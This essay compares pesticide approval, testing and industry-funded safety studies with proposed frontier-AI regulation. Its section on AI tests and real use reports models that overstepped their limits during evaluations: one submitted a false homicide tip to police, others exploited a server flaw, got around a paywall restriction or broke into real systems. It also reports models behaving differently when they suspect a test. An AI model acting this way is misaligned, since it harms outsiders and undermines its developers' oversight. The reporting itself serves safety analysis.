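Congress added conditional approval to FIFRA in 1978, letting companies sell pesticides while some required data are still missing. At the time, older products were on sale with far less data than the 1972 rewrite of the law required of new ones, so EPA could keep a company out of the market for lacking studies that its established rivals had never done. EPA may grant conditional approval to a near copy of a registered product, a new use of a registered pesticide, or a new active ingredient whose maker has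 not had time to finish a required study.

Conditional approval depends on someone checking that companies send the missing studies. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that EPA had no reliable count of the conditional approvals it had granted. EPA's database did not let staff change a product's status once the company had supplied the data, so the count was too high. Staff had also labelled approvals "conditional" for reasons the law does not recognise, such as a pending change to the label. More seriously, EPA had no reliable way to track whether companies had sent their studies on time. The GAO did not show that dangerous products had reached the market as a result, but EPA was poorly placed to know whether any had.

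#### Clothianidin

Seed companies coat seeds with the insecticide clothianidin, which spreads through the growing plant into its pollen and nectar. A contact dose of about 0.04 micrograms kills half of the honeybees exposed to it. That is roughly 250 times less than the 11-microgram threshold for further bee testing on EPA's list. In February 2003, EPA scientists wanted a field study of bee colonies before approval. By April they had agreed that Bayer, the manufacturer, could sell clothianidin for maize and canola seed first and deliver the study by December 2004.

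Bayer missed that date. Its researchers eventually placed hives in one-hectare plots of canola in Canada, some grown from treated seed and some from untreated seed, and found no lasting difference between the colonies. EPA's scientists accepted the study in 2007, and in April 2010 the agency made the approval unconditional. That November, other EPA reviewers downgraded the study and said another was needed. Honeybees forage over several kilometres, so colonies in both groups could have fed largely outside their own plots.

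American farmers planted clothianidin-treated seed for seven years while EPA waited for a study of its effect on bee colonies, and the study gave a weak answer. EPA had set a deadline but had not made sure that the study's design could settle the question. By the time reviewers objected, the condition had been lifted and the seed was in wide use. The study's flaws do not prove that the seed treatments were destroying colonies.

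#### Flubendiamide

EPA wrote a better condition for flubendiamide, an insecticide that farmers used on about 200 crops, including almonds, tobacco and soybeans. Flubendiamide breaks down into a longer-lasting chemical that is highly toxic to small freshwater animals. When EPA approved it in 2008, nobody knew whether strips of vegetation beside fields would keep enough of that chemical out of ponds and streams. Bayer and its partner Nichino agreed to study this. They also agreed that if EPA concluded from the data that the product posed an unreasonable risk, they would ask EPA within a week to cancel the approval.

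In January 2016 EPA told the companies that it had reached that conclusion. Bayer refused to withdraw the product. It argued that EPA had relied on exaggerated computer models rather than years of water samples, and that a company could not lawfully be made to give up its right to a full hearing. EPA began cancellation proceedings in March, an administrative judge ruled for the agency in June, and EPA's appeals board confirmed the cancellation at the end of July. Farmers could still use stock they had already bought.

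Six months is fast for removing a pesticide against its maker's wishes. EPA managed it because the hearing dealt with whether Bayer had kept its promise and what should happen to existing stocks. In an ordinary cancellation, EPA would have had to defend its science. Bayer's complaint was reasonable, since no judge ever weighed its water samples against EPA's models, but Bayer had accepted those terms in return for eight years of sales it might not otherwise have had.

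#### Dicamba

Dicamba is an old weedkiller that can evaporate from leaves after spraying and drift onto neighbouring fields. In 2016 EPA approved a new use, spraying it over soybeans and cotton that Monsanto had engineered to survive it. The approval ran for only two years so that EPA could let it lapse if drift proved serious. In the 2017 season, states investigated about 2,700 complaints, and university weed scientists estimated that dicamba had damaged 3.6 million acres of soybeans that lacked the engineered trait.

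EPA nevertheless extended the approval in 2018 for another two years, with more restrictions on the label. In June 2020 a federal appeals court struck it down. The judges found that EPA had understated the damage by treating reported injuries as only alleged and declining to estimate their extent. They also found that it had ignored other problems, including evidence that farmers could hardly follow the label in real conditions and the strain on relations between neighbours. EPA approved the use again that October, this time unconditionally. In February 2024 a court in Arizona struck down that approval too, because EPA had not properly invited public comment. After both rulings, EPA let farmers use much of the dicamba already in the supply chain.

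In February 2026 EPA again approved this use of dicamba, for the 2026 and 2027 growing seasons, with the long and demanding labels that Hockenberry and colleagues examined. Expiry dates have given EPA regular opportunities to end the use, but so far only the courts have taken it off the market. An expiry date forces a new decision, but by then the regulator also faces farmers who have bought the seed and planned their season around the product.

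#### Gaps and emergencies in Europe

The European Commission may also approve an active substance on condition that the company supplies "confirmatory" information afterwards. Campaigners complained that the Commission was using this procedure to fill real gaps in the evidence, although the word "confirmatory" implies that the main question is already settled. In 2016 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission might be too lenient. The glyphosate renewal includes such a condition. The companies must report on indirect harm to biodiversity, such as birds losing their food when weeds and insects disappear, within three years of officials agreeing on a method for studying it.

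National governments can also allow a product in an emergency. Article 53 of Regulation 1107/2009 lets them authorise limited and controlled use for up to 120 days against a danger that they cannot contain by any other reasonable means. After the EU banned outdoor use of clothianidin and two related insecticides in 2018, several countries used Article 53 to keep treating sugar beet seed with them, some of them year after year. The European Food Safety Authority examined 17 such authorisations from 2020 and 2021 and judged them all justified, mostly because farmers had no adequate alternative.

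In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Belgian case brought by environmental groups and a beekeeper. It held that a country cannot use Article 53 to permit seed treatments that the EU has expressly prohibited, however urgent the need. The agency's finding was therefore irrelevant to these products. Countries can still grant emergency authorisations for substances that the EU has not specifically banned.

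### What an AI dossier would contain

Today, state laws would determine most of what an American AI developer puts in its dossier. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these laws with a June 2026 federal draft, the Great American AI Act. According to the paper, the developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. Under the draft, this report would cover the model's intended uses and restrictions, its risk assessments, outsiders' role in them, and the steps taken to reduce risk. A large developer's safety framework must also cover its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its protection against theft of the model, and its rules for using models internally.

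Federal bills would add outside checks. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July version of the bill would require large developers to undergo an annual audit of whether they were following their own frameworks. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records. In the EU, companies that have signed the code of practice under the AI Act send regulators a safety report on each of their most powerful models. The report must cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

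These files are much narrower than a pesticide dossier. Part 158 covers harms from mild skin irritation to cancer, while FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. A model that gave thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice could cause more total harm without any one incident reaching that threshold. Pesticide law doesn't exempt chemicals that cost little to develop, but the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that reached the same capabilities with less computation would have no obligations under it.

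FRONTIER would judge a developer's precautions by a standard similar to FIFRA's. The verification organisation would ask whether they are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. But FRONTIER assigns the burden of proof differently from FIFRA. If a developer challenged an emergency order against a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer would have to produce evidence, but the model would stay on the market if the evidence were inconclusive. The MONITOR Act comes closest to reversing this, because it requires prior approval.

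The larger gap is that the state laws and federal drafts, unlike Part 158, do not list the tests to run. They tell developers to assess catastrophic risks and describe their methods. FRONTIER would give officials 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, but the history of medicines suggests that detailed instructions could take longer. Cook and colleagues found that US regulators published guidelines for environmental assessments of human medicines three years after making the assessments mandatory. For veterinary medicines, the delay was eight years. Companies may have obtained licences in the meantime with inadequate assessments.

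China's question-bank standard for public chatbots is the closest existing counterpart to a guideline study. It mainly tests whether answers are acceptable, which is easier to standardise than testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A fixed test of dangerous abilities would also become less reliable once its questions were public, because they could end up in the next model's training data. By contrast, publishing the protocol of a rat study does not change how the rats respond to the pesticide. A regulator could keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, but developers would then know less about what they had to pass, and results from different years would be harder to compare.

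AI also has no equivalent of the NOAEL. Toxicologists can raise a dose step by step until they see harm. Evaluators can give a model more time, better tools or more attempts, but these do not form a single scale, and a model that fails today may succeed once somebody finds a better prompt. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, included a margin to allow for this. The company planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and to set its warning thresholds about sixfold below the level it considered dangerous. This resembles dividing a NOAEL by a safety factor, but toxicologists had decades of data on how people and animals differ, and Anthropic had nothing comparable.

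A developer would also have to state in its dossier which version of the model it tested. It can test the model with safeguards switched off, which shows what a thief or a successful jailbreaker might get, or test the finished service with its filters in place. This resembles the choice between testing a pesticide's active ingredient and testing the product. AI regulators would probably want both kinds of test and a rule on when a modified model needs new ones. The July FRONTIER text would require a new transparency report after a "substantial" modification and leave officials to define that term.

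### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access in steps. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November while it watched for misuse. The June 2026 executive order sets out a voluntary sequence in which the government gets access first, then trusted partners, then everyone. GPT-5.6's limited preview followed a similar sequence.

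Staged release, like conditional approval, lets people use a product before the evidence is complete. But it limits how many people are exposed in the meantime, which conditional approval usually does not. For example, clothianidin went onto seed across the country while EPA waited for its bee study. The experimental use permit is a closer match to staged release. It lets a company try an unregistered pesticide on a limited area to collect the data it needs for registration. Companies generally need one for trials on more than ten acres.

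Small stages can miss rare harms, which may not appear among a few hundred trusted partners. Those partners are also unlikely to include the people most inclined to misuse the model. The stages produce evidence only if someone decides beforehand what to measure in each and what result would stop the next. Bayer's agreement on flubendiamide set such terms in advance, including the week in which the company had to act. The June order limits the duration of the government's early access, but it does not make wider release depend on what testers find.

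Under FRONTIER's emergency orders, by contrast, the government would have to justify keeping a model off the market. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the model would go back on the market unless the Secretary made a fresh finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

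## Harms that tests before sale do not find

A company can submit every study a regulator asks for and still sell a product that does serious harm. The studies may miss the harm because nobody tested for it, or because it is too rare to show up in a normal sample, takes longer to appear than the study lasts, depends on a second chemical, or arises only when a whole region uses the product. A regulator can require a missing test, but no laboratory test can reproduce the effects of using a product across an entire river basin.

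### Neonicotinoids and bees

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that attack insects' nervous systems. They include clothianidin, which American farmers used for years while EPA waited for a bee study, as well as imidacloprid and thiamethoxam. Manufacturers began selling neonicotinoids in the 1990s, and many farmers plant seeds coated with them, which leaves small amounts in the crop's pollen and nectar.

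The standard honeybee tests at the time counted deaths over only 48 hours. Technicians put adult worker bees in small cages, commonly 30 bees for each dose, and either dabbed the chemical on their bodies or mixed it into sugar water. They then worked out the dose that killed half the bees. European regulators divided the spraying rate, in grams per hectare, by that dose, in micrograms per bee, and investigated further if the result was above 50. A spray used at 100 grams per hectare with a lethal dose of 10 micrograms per bee would score 10 and pass.

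This calculation suits a spray that lands on bees but is of little use for a coated seed, which exposes bees to tiny amounts of pesticide in their food for weeks. The cage test also recorded little except death, so a bee that could no longer find its way home counted as a survivor.

In 2012 two teams published experiments on this kind of damage. Mickaël Henry and colleagues in France glued radio tags to 653 honeybees, fed some of them a dose of thiamethoxam too small to kill them, and released them up to a kilometre from the hive. They estimated that the insecticide kept 10 to 32 percent of the dosed bees from returning, after allowing for untreated bees that also got lost. Losses were highest among bees released in unfamiliar places. In Scotland, Penelope Whitehorn and colleagues fed bumblebee colonies imidacloprid for two weeks, at levels meant to match those in treated crops, then left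 the colonies outdoors for six weeks. The treated colonies were about a tenth lighter than the untreated ones at the end and produced 85 percent fewer queens. Since only new queens survive the winter, that would leave far fewer colonies the next year.

The manufacturers objected that the experiments were unrealistic. Henry's bees took their dose in one meal, and Whitehorn's had no untreated food during the two weeks. Other scientists showed that Henry's prediction that whole colonies could collapse depended on a low estimate of how fast a colony replaces its workers in spring. This criticism did not undermine the finding that individual bees got lost, but field trials were needed to show whether those losses mattered to a colony in a real landscape.

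#### The Swedish trial

Maj Rundlöf and colleagues published one of the most influential trials in 2015. According to the review *The environmental risks of neonicotinoid pesticides*, they paired 16 oilseed rape fields in southern Sweden by landscape. In each pair, one field chosen at random was sown with seed coated with clothianidin and the other with seed without it. They put six bumblebee colonies and 27 cocoons of a solitary bee beside every field. The solitary bees nested at six of the eight untreated fields and at none of the treated ones. If the coating made no difference, the bees in all six of those pairs would nest only at fields with the same treatment about 3% of the time. The bumblebee colonies beside treated fields grew less and produced fewer offspring.

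Honeybees did better. *Clothianidin seed-treatment has no detectable negative impact on honeybee colonies* reports a 2014 repeat of the trial on some of the same farms, with the treated and untreated locations swapped. A honeybee colony has tens of thousands of workers and can replace many of those it loses. A bumblebee colony has at most a few hundred, and a solitary bee raises her young alone. Honeybees, the species used in the standard cage test, were therefore the best able of these bees to withstand the losses.

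Bayer, which makes clothianidin, disputed how widely the Swedish result applied. *Review of field and monitoring studies*, which a Bayer scientist co-wrote, pointed out that the Swedish pollen and nectar contained far more clothianidin than samples from other trials. In a Bayer-funded study in northern Germany, *Large-scale monitoring of effects of clothianidin-dressed oilseed rape seeds on pollinating insects*, most samples contained less than 1 microgram per kilogram. The pollen collected by the Swedish honeybees averaged 13.9 micrograms per kilogram, and the nectar averaged 10.3. But the Swedish farmers sowed their rape in spring and the German farmers in autumn, and spring-sown rape usually carries more insecticide when it flowers. Farmers grow both, so the objection limits the Swedish finding to spring-sown rape but does not refute it.

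The bumblebee part of the German study, *Large-scale monitoring of effects of clothianidin-dressed OSR seeds on pollinating insects*, found no harm, and the German researchers criticised the Swedish methods. Rundlöf's colonies differed from one another at the start, and her team ended the experiment when the first new queens emerged, which the German researchers considered too early. These weaknesses affected colonies at both treated and untreated fields, so they are more likely to have obscured a difference than to have created one. The German researchers also describe a British field trial that found no link between neonicotinoids and the success of bumblebee colonies, and a later analysis of the same data that concluded there was harm.

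#### Three countries, three results

Woodcock, Bullock and colleagues (2017), in *Country-specific effects of neonicotinoid pesticides on honey bees and wild bees*, ran a larger trial at 33 sites, each with about 63 hectares of autumn-sown oilseed rape. They grouped the sites in threes and randomly assigned one in each group to clothianidin, one to thiamethoxam and one to seed without a neonicotinoid. These were the results for honeybees:

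| Country | Sites | Colonies while the crop flowered | Colonies after the winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 12 | Harmed | 24 percent fewer workers with clothianidin, no significant effect of thiamethoxam |
| United Kingdom | 12 | Harmed | Too many colonies died for a formal analysis |
| Germany | 9 | Helped | No effect |

Clothianidin would have passed a trial held only in Germany, but one held only in Hungary would have produced strong evidence against it. Woodcock and colleagues suspect that local conditions explain the difference. The Hungarian and British colonies had more disease and fed more on oilseed rape than the German ones did. A regulator who approves a product on the strength of one good field trial is relying partly on where the company ran the trial.

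Among wild bees, the seed treatment did not directly change how many queens bumblebees produced or how many egg cells solitary bees built. But both numbers were lower where nests contained more neonicotinoid residue. The link was weak, with residue accounting for 13.5 percent of the variation in queen numbers and under 1 percent of the variation in egg cells. Some of the residue was imidacloprid, which the experiment did not use and which probably came from earlier farming.

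Syngenta, which makes thiamethoxam, and Bayer paid for the honeybee work. An independent committee checked the design and analysis, according to *First pan-European field study shows neonicotinoid pesticides harm honeybees and wild bees*, the research centre's announcement. The companies rejected the headline conclusion and stressed that most measurements showed no effect. They had a point, because researchers who compare many outcomes will find some differences by chance, and the treatments did not affect whether hives survived the winter. The trial supports the claim that harm varies from place to place more strongly than the claim that clothianidin reduces a colony's workers by 24 percent.

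The EU restricted three neonicotinoids in 2013 and banned their outdoor use in 2018, though several countries continued to allow some uses under emergency authorisations. By then farmers had been using imidacloprid for more than 20 years.

### Long delays

DDT's effect on birds took about as long to discover. Farmers began spraying it widely just after the Second World War. In 1967 the British ornithologist Derek Ratcliffe compared eggs from old collections with recent ones and found that peregrine falcon eggshells had become about a fifth thinner since the late 1940s. Parent birds were crushing their eggs. By the mid-1960s peregrines had already stopped breeding in the eastern United States. Experiments on captive ducks and kestrels then confirmed that DDE, a chemical that forms as DDT breaks down, thins eggshells.

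No regulator had required a test of bird reproduction before DDT went on sale. Even if one had, a laboratory would probably have used chickens or quail, which are much less sensitive to DDE than falcons. Falcons also eat other birds, so they take in DDE that has built up along the food chain. A test on chickens or quail could have made DDT look safer than it was.

Cancer can take even longer to appear. German winegrowers on the Moselle sprayed their vines with arsenic until the government banned it in 1942, and doctors were still finding lung, liver and skin cancers among them in the 1950s and later. Two-year studies in rats are meant to reveal such delayed effects within the animal's lifetime. They work only if the chemical also causes cancer in rats, and researchers found it hard to show that arsenic, a known human carcinogen, causes cancer in animals.

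Farmers injected DBCP into the soil to kill worms that attack roots. Its harm to people was discovered only after years of use, but its makers, Dow and Shell, had an earlier warning. In 1961 scientists working with the two companies published a study showing that DBCP shrank the testicles of rats even at the lowest dose tested, yet it stayed on sale. In 1977 workers at a pesticide factory in Lathrop, California, noticed that few of them had fathered children recently, and doctors found that about half of the 25 men they examined had few sperm or none. EPA suspended most uses of DBCP that year and nearly all of the rest in 1979.

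For 16 years after the rat study, nobody with the power to act checked workers' fertility. Another test before sale would not have helped, because the existing one had already identified the organ at risk. Regulators who blame every late discovery on missing data may require more studies when they should have acted on one they already had.

### Effects too rare for the sample

Suppose a laboratory gives a chemical to 50 rats and none develops a tumour. At the usual 95 percent level of confidence, the true tumour rate could still be nearly 6 percent. If each rat has a probability *p* of developing a tumour, the chance that none of the 50 does is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 5.8 percent. Statisticians estimate this limit with the rule of three, which puts the highest plausible rate after *n* tests without a failure at about 3 divided by *n*.

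| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 percent | 60 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03 percent | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003 percent | 3,000 |

Tumours in untreated rats further complicate cancer studies. Even if none of 50 untreated rats developed tumours, six of the 50 treated rats would have to develop them before the difference passed the usual statistical test. That is 12 percent of the group, while regulators hope to keep the added lifetime risk to people near one in a million. Laboratories therefore give animals far higher doses than people will ever encounter, to make a rare effect common enough to see. Toxicologists then have to estimate the effects of low doses, which they cannot check by experiment without millions of animals.

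The antibiotic chloramphenicol, on sale from 1949, destroys the bone marrow of perhaps one patient in 30,000, so a trial of 1,000 patients would have had about a 3 percent chance of including even one case. No pesticide provides as clear an example of a rare harm, probably because a doctor knows who took a drug and when, while most people cannot say which pesticides they have been exposed to.

An AI model that completes 10,000 test runs without a dangerous failure could still have a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. That would mean 300,000 failures over a billion uses, a number popular models reach quickly. This estimate holds only if the test runs are a random sample of real use. They rarely are, because developers write the test tasks and some users look for requests that nobody thought to test. Once one of those users finds a request that causes a dangerous failure, thousands of others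 can copy it.

### Mixtures

People and animals are exposed to pesticides in combination, but laboratories mostly test them one at a time. Benbrook, Perry and colleagues (2021), in *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides*, criticise regulators' near-total focus on pure active ingredients and the secrecy around the other ingredients in a product. For decades, many glyphosate weedkillers, including Roundup, contained tallow amine, a soapy ingredient that helps the weedkiller stick to leaves and is more toxic than glyphosate to fish and other water animals. The EU banned it from glyphosate products in 2016, about 40 years after Roundup first went on sale.

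Different products can also interact, and fungicides and insecticides often end up on the same flowering crop. In a 2004 laboratory experiment, Takao Iwasa and colleagues found that certain fungicides made thiacloprid, a neonicotinoid considered relatively safe for bees, hundreds of times more toxic to them.

Regulators cannot test every combination, because the EU allows roughly 400 active substances, which make 79,800 possible pairs and more than 10 million groups of three. They could test the mixtures that farmers use most, or chemicals that act on the body in the same way. American law already requires the second approach for residues in food. That rule would not cover the interaction with fungicides, in which one chemical stops the bee from breaking down another that works differently.

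### Harm at the scale of a landscape

*Overhaul environmental risk assessment for pesticides* (Topping, Aldrich and Berny, 2020) extends the criticism from mixtures to whole landscapes. *Experts call for overhaul of pesticide regulations* (2020) explains that many of the rules date from the early 1990s, when regulators thought in terms of "one pesticide, one use". A regulator judges whether the damage from one substance on one crop would be acceptable, assuming that wildlife can recover. But an insect that survives one spraying may meet another chemical in the next field, while also coping with fewer hedges for shelter and a changing climate. Many approvals that are each reasonable alone may together cause a decline that no regulator assessed.

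This is hard to prove. Topping acknowledged in Popular Science's *Pesticide testing is flawed* that scientists cannot directly link the loss of biodiversity to pesticides. Moore, McCarroll-Butler and colleagues, most of whom work for Syngenta, argue in *How Protective to the Environment is the Pesticide Risk Assessment* (2021) that the public underestimates the protection the American system gives. They point out that a product typically needs more than 100 studies. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks regulators barely look at pesticides, but it does not answer Topping's objection, because another 100 studies of a single substance would still not show what several substances do together. Some regulators' scientists seem to agree with Topping. Duquesne, Aldrich and colleagues, who include staff of the German, French, Swedish and EU agencies, propose an assessment that covers the wider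 system in *Advancing environmental risk assessment (ERA) of plant protection products*.

*An update of the Worldwide Integrated Assessment (WIA) on systemic insecticides* describes a study that used records of 62 wild bee species in England from 1994 to 2011. Oilseed rape treated with these insecticides arrived in 2002. Species were more likely to disappear from places with more of the treated crop, and the effect was three times larger for species that feed on rape. That difference suggests the insecticide was a cause. But species that do not feed on rape declined too, so either the chemical was spreading to other plants or something else about these farms was harming bees. Nobody could have run this study before approval, because it needed years of insecticide use across a country.

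#### Glyphosate and infant deaths in Brazil

Effects on human health can be just as hard to study at this scale. *Down the River* (Dias, Rocha and Soares, 2020) used a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control expose some people more than others. In the mid-2000s Brazil legalised soybeans engineered to survive glyphosate. Because of soil and climate, farmers gained more from the new seed in some districts than in others, and those who gained more tended to spray more. The study compared births in places that received river water from those districts.

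Infant mortality rose by 5 percent, or 503 extra deaths a year, in the affected towns of the south and centre-west, according to *Glifosato associa-se a mortalidade infantil rio abaixo*, from Insper, the institute where Soares works. More babies were also born early or underweight. Dias says in Dialogue Earth's *The sick children of Brazilian agriculture* that some effect was still measurable 100 kilometres from the fields.

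No town could have noticed this by itself. About 17 of every 1,000 babies in Brazil died in their first year at the time, so a 5 percent rise meant one extra death in about 1,200 births. A town with 500 births a year would see one more death every two or three years, and no doctor could tell which death was the extra one.

The method deals with some rival explanations, since the suitability of a district's soil should not affect babies downstream except through farming. It does not separate the effects of glyphosate from those of other changes that came with the new soybeans, such as other pesticides, fertiliser or cleared land. The economists also did not measure how much glyphosate individual mothers drank. Brazil allows up to 500 micrograms per litre in drinking water, so someone who drank two litres a day at that limit would take in 1 milligram a day. The EU considers 30 milligrams a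 day safe for a 60-kilogram adult. Either the animal studies missed an effect on pregnancy at very low doses, or part of the harm came from something else in the water. The study is strong evidence that the spread of this way of farming caused deaths downstream, but weaker evidence that glyphosate alone was responsible.

### AI tests and real use

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model that had been on sale since the previous October, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a police page about the murder, and the model used its form to say that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the site gave no description. The police learned of the tip only when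 Anthropic told them in October, and found that their system had marked it as spam.

Anthropic's instructions to the model covered the forms of misconduct the company had thought of. They forbade it to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The honeybee tests had the same weakness, because technicians counted dead bees and missed the ones that got lost.

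The false tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude used a software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server, or got around a restriction to reach paywalled data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says that in most cases, a model could not complete its task and worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. It considers the real-world impact minimal, and the known cases support that. But these cases arose when models were using the live internet, and a test on a closed system would have missed many of them.

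Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it trusts its monitoring. This protects outsiders, but it also makes the tests less like the conditions in which customers use the model. Pesticide companies face a milder form of this trade-off, since cage tests are safer and cheaper than field tests but provide less information. They can get a permit to spray a few acres, whereas it is harder to isolate a small part of the internet for a test.

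A developer may be slow to find rare events even in its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests that the company believed had no connection to the internet. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It did not find the fourth, from January, until August, and then scanned 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious. Most of those runs gave the model no opportunity to break into a real system, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate, and a regulator who received only the total could not judge how safe the model was.

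Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. A regulator therefore could not correct for the gap by assuming that models always behave worse in real use than in tests, as toxicologists assume for chemicals when they divide a NOAEL by 100.

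Other causes of latent harm probably carry over to AI. A test that lasts an afternoon cannot show how a year of daily conversation affects a lonely teenager. Customers connect models to software and other models that the developer never tested them with. Some harm would appear only when many people relied on the same model. For example, applicants whom a hiring model wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere if only one employer uses it, but may find no work if every employer in the industry does. This could happen even if the model's error rate stayed the same as in the test.

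## Safety studies paid for by the seller

Pesticide companies choose the laboratories that test their products, pay for the work and send the results to the regulator. Some companies run tests at their own facilities. More often a company hires an outside laboratory, which doses the animals, analyses the data and writes the report. The laboratory knows its client hopes for a favourable result, and it wants to win the next contract.

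Regulators accept safety studies paid for by the seller largely because of cost. Companies sent EPA between 7,000 and about 10,000 pesticide studies a year from 2009 to 2013, according to GAO's *Pesticide Safety* (2014). If EPA had paid for them, taxpayers would have funded the development of private products, including ones that never reached the market. It is also hard to give sellers the burden of proof without expecting them to supply the evidence.

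A laboratory can invent results, and a company can withhold an unfavorable study. A real study, properly submitted, can still be designed or interpreted in a way that hides harm. Companies can also influence the scientific literature that regulators, courts and journalists read. These problems need different remedies. For example, an inspector who checks a laboratory's records will not find out that the company left the finished study out of its application.

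### Invented results

In the early 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. Rosner and Markowitz (2023), in *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It*, put its output at about 22,000 toxicology studies, more than a third of all the tests done by the country's private laboratories. An assistant toxicologist later testified that nobody had recorded some of the rats' body weights, and that Paul Wright, the head of the toxicology laboratory, made up the missing numbers "out of his head". Staff also replaced dead rats with live ones without recording it.

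In 1976 inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration noticed that the laboratory's raw data did not match its reports. Federal investigators later invalidated several hundred studies, and companies had to retest hundreds of chemicals. EPA (1983) acknowledged that it had already registered some pesticides based on the false data. In 1983 a federal court in Chicago convicted Wright and two other former officials of the laboratory of fraud. The charges centred on an antibacterial ingredient in soap, but the laboratory had also tested many pesticides.

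At least one client, Monsanto, knew more than it admitted. Wright worked for Monsanto both before and after his time at the laboratory. In 1975 a Monsanto manager asked the laboratory to change "slightly tumorigenic" to "does not appear to be carcinogenic" in a draft report on PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, and the laboratory did so. Government inspectors also found evidence that Monsanto had known of significant problems at the laboratory before submitting a study of its weedkiller Machete. Rosner and Markowitz have been expert witnesses against Monsanto in lawsuits over PCBs, but their account is based on the company's own documents, and the convictions do not depend on it. The scandal has little bearing on the present evidence on glyphosate. In *Testing fraud* (2005), Monsanto accepted that some of the laboratory's Roundup studies were invalid and said that it had repeated them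 all.

The scandal led to rules called good laboratory practice. The Food and Drug Administration issued its version in 1978, and the OECD followed in 1981. EPA adopted rules for pesticide toxicology studies in 1983 and extended them to nearly all pesticide studies in 1989. Good laboratory practice rules cover staff training, equipment calibration, sample handling and, above all, record keeping, so that an inspector can trace a figure in the final report back to the original measurement. A laboratory can obey these rules, follow an accepted test guideline and still run a study poorly suited to finding a particular harm.

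The rules deter fraud only if someone inspects the laboratories. From 2009 to 2013, EPA inspected between 51 and 80 of about 1,400 laboratories a year. At that rate, the average laboratory could expect an inspection roughly once in 20 years, while most other OECD countries inspect theirs every two years. By 2013, EPA had four inspectors left and was spending less than $100 on the inspection programme for each study it received. Most inspections took place after EPA had decided on the pesticide. Over five years, EPA refused or revoked no registrations because of an inspection, though it made companies repeat some studies. Manufacturers complained to the GAO that inspections were too rare, because foreign regulators may not trust an uninspected laboratory.

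Fabrication has not disappeared. EPA stopped accepting studies from Palamur Biosciences, a laboratory in India, after Indian inspectors found signs that it might have falsified data (EPA, 2024). Inspections can work, then, but EPA sometimes depends on other governments to do them.

### Studies that companies did not submit

A developmental neurotoxicity study tests whether a chemical harms the growing brain. Technicians dose female rats during pregnancy and nursing, then examine the pups' brains and test their movement, startle responses, learning and memory. EU law does not routinely require such a study, but a company that has done one must report it or justify leaving it out.

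Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, checked whether companies were obeying EU disclosure rules. They found 35 developmental neurotoxicity studies that companies had given to EPA and looked for each one in the most recent EU dossier for the same substance. Nine of the studies, or 26 percent, were missing, and none of the nine dossiers explained why.

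| Substance | Study | Paid for by | Latest EU applicant | Effect of the study on EU decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abamectin | 2005, repeated 2007 | Syngenta | Five other companies | Lower safety limits, fewer permitted uses |
| Buprofezin | About 2002 | Unknown | Nihon Nohyaku | Unknown |
| Ethoprophos | 2004 | Bayer | AMVAC | Contributed to the end of its approval |
| Fenamidone | 2005 | Bayer | Bayer | Could have led to a stricter hazard label |
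| Fenamiphos | 2004 | Bayer | AMVAC | None |
| Fluazinam | 2005 | Ishihara Sangyo Kaisha | A group including Ishihara | Could lower a safety limit |
| Glyphosate-trimesium | 2001 | Syngenta | A group including Syngenta | Could lower a safety limit |
| Pymetrozine | 2003 | Syngenta | Syngenta | Contributed to a stricter hazard label |
| Pyridaben | 2007 | Nissan Chemical | Nissan Chemical | Could lower a safety limit |

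Three of the missing studies changed EU decisions once regulators had them, and another four might have. The clearest case is a study of abamectin that showed delayed sexual development in young rats. European regulators now base their safety limits for abamectin on this study. It had existed since 2005, but Syngenta did not give it to EU authorities until Austrian officials asked for it more than ten years later.

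In the case of the fungicide fluazinam, children may bear the risk in the meantime. Apple growers in South Tyrol, in northern Italy, use a lot of it. Researchers sampled grass at 24 playgrounds near orchards and vineyards there and found fluazinam at seven in spring and 12 in summer. This does not show that any child was harmed, but Italian officials could not properly judge the risk to children's brains without the study on brain development.

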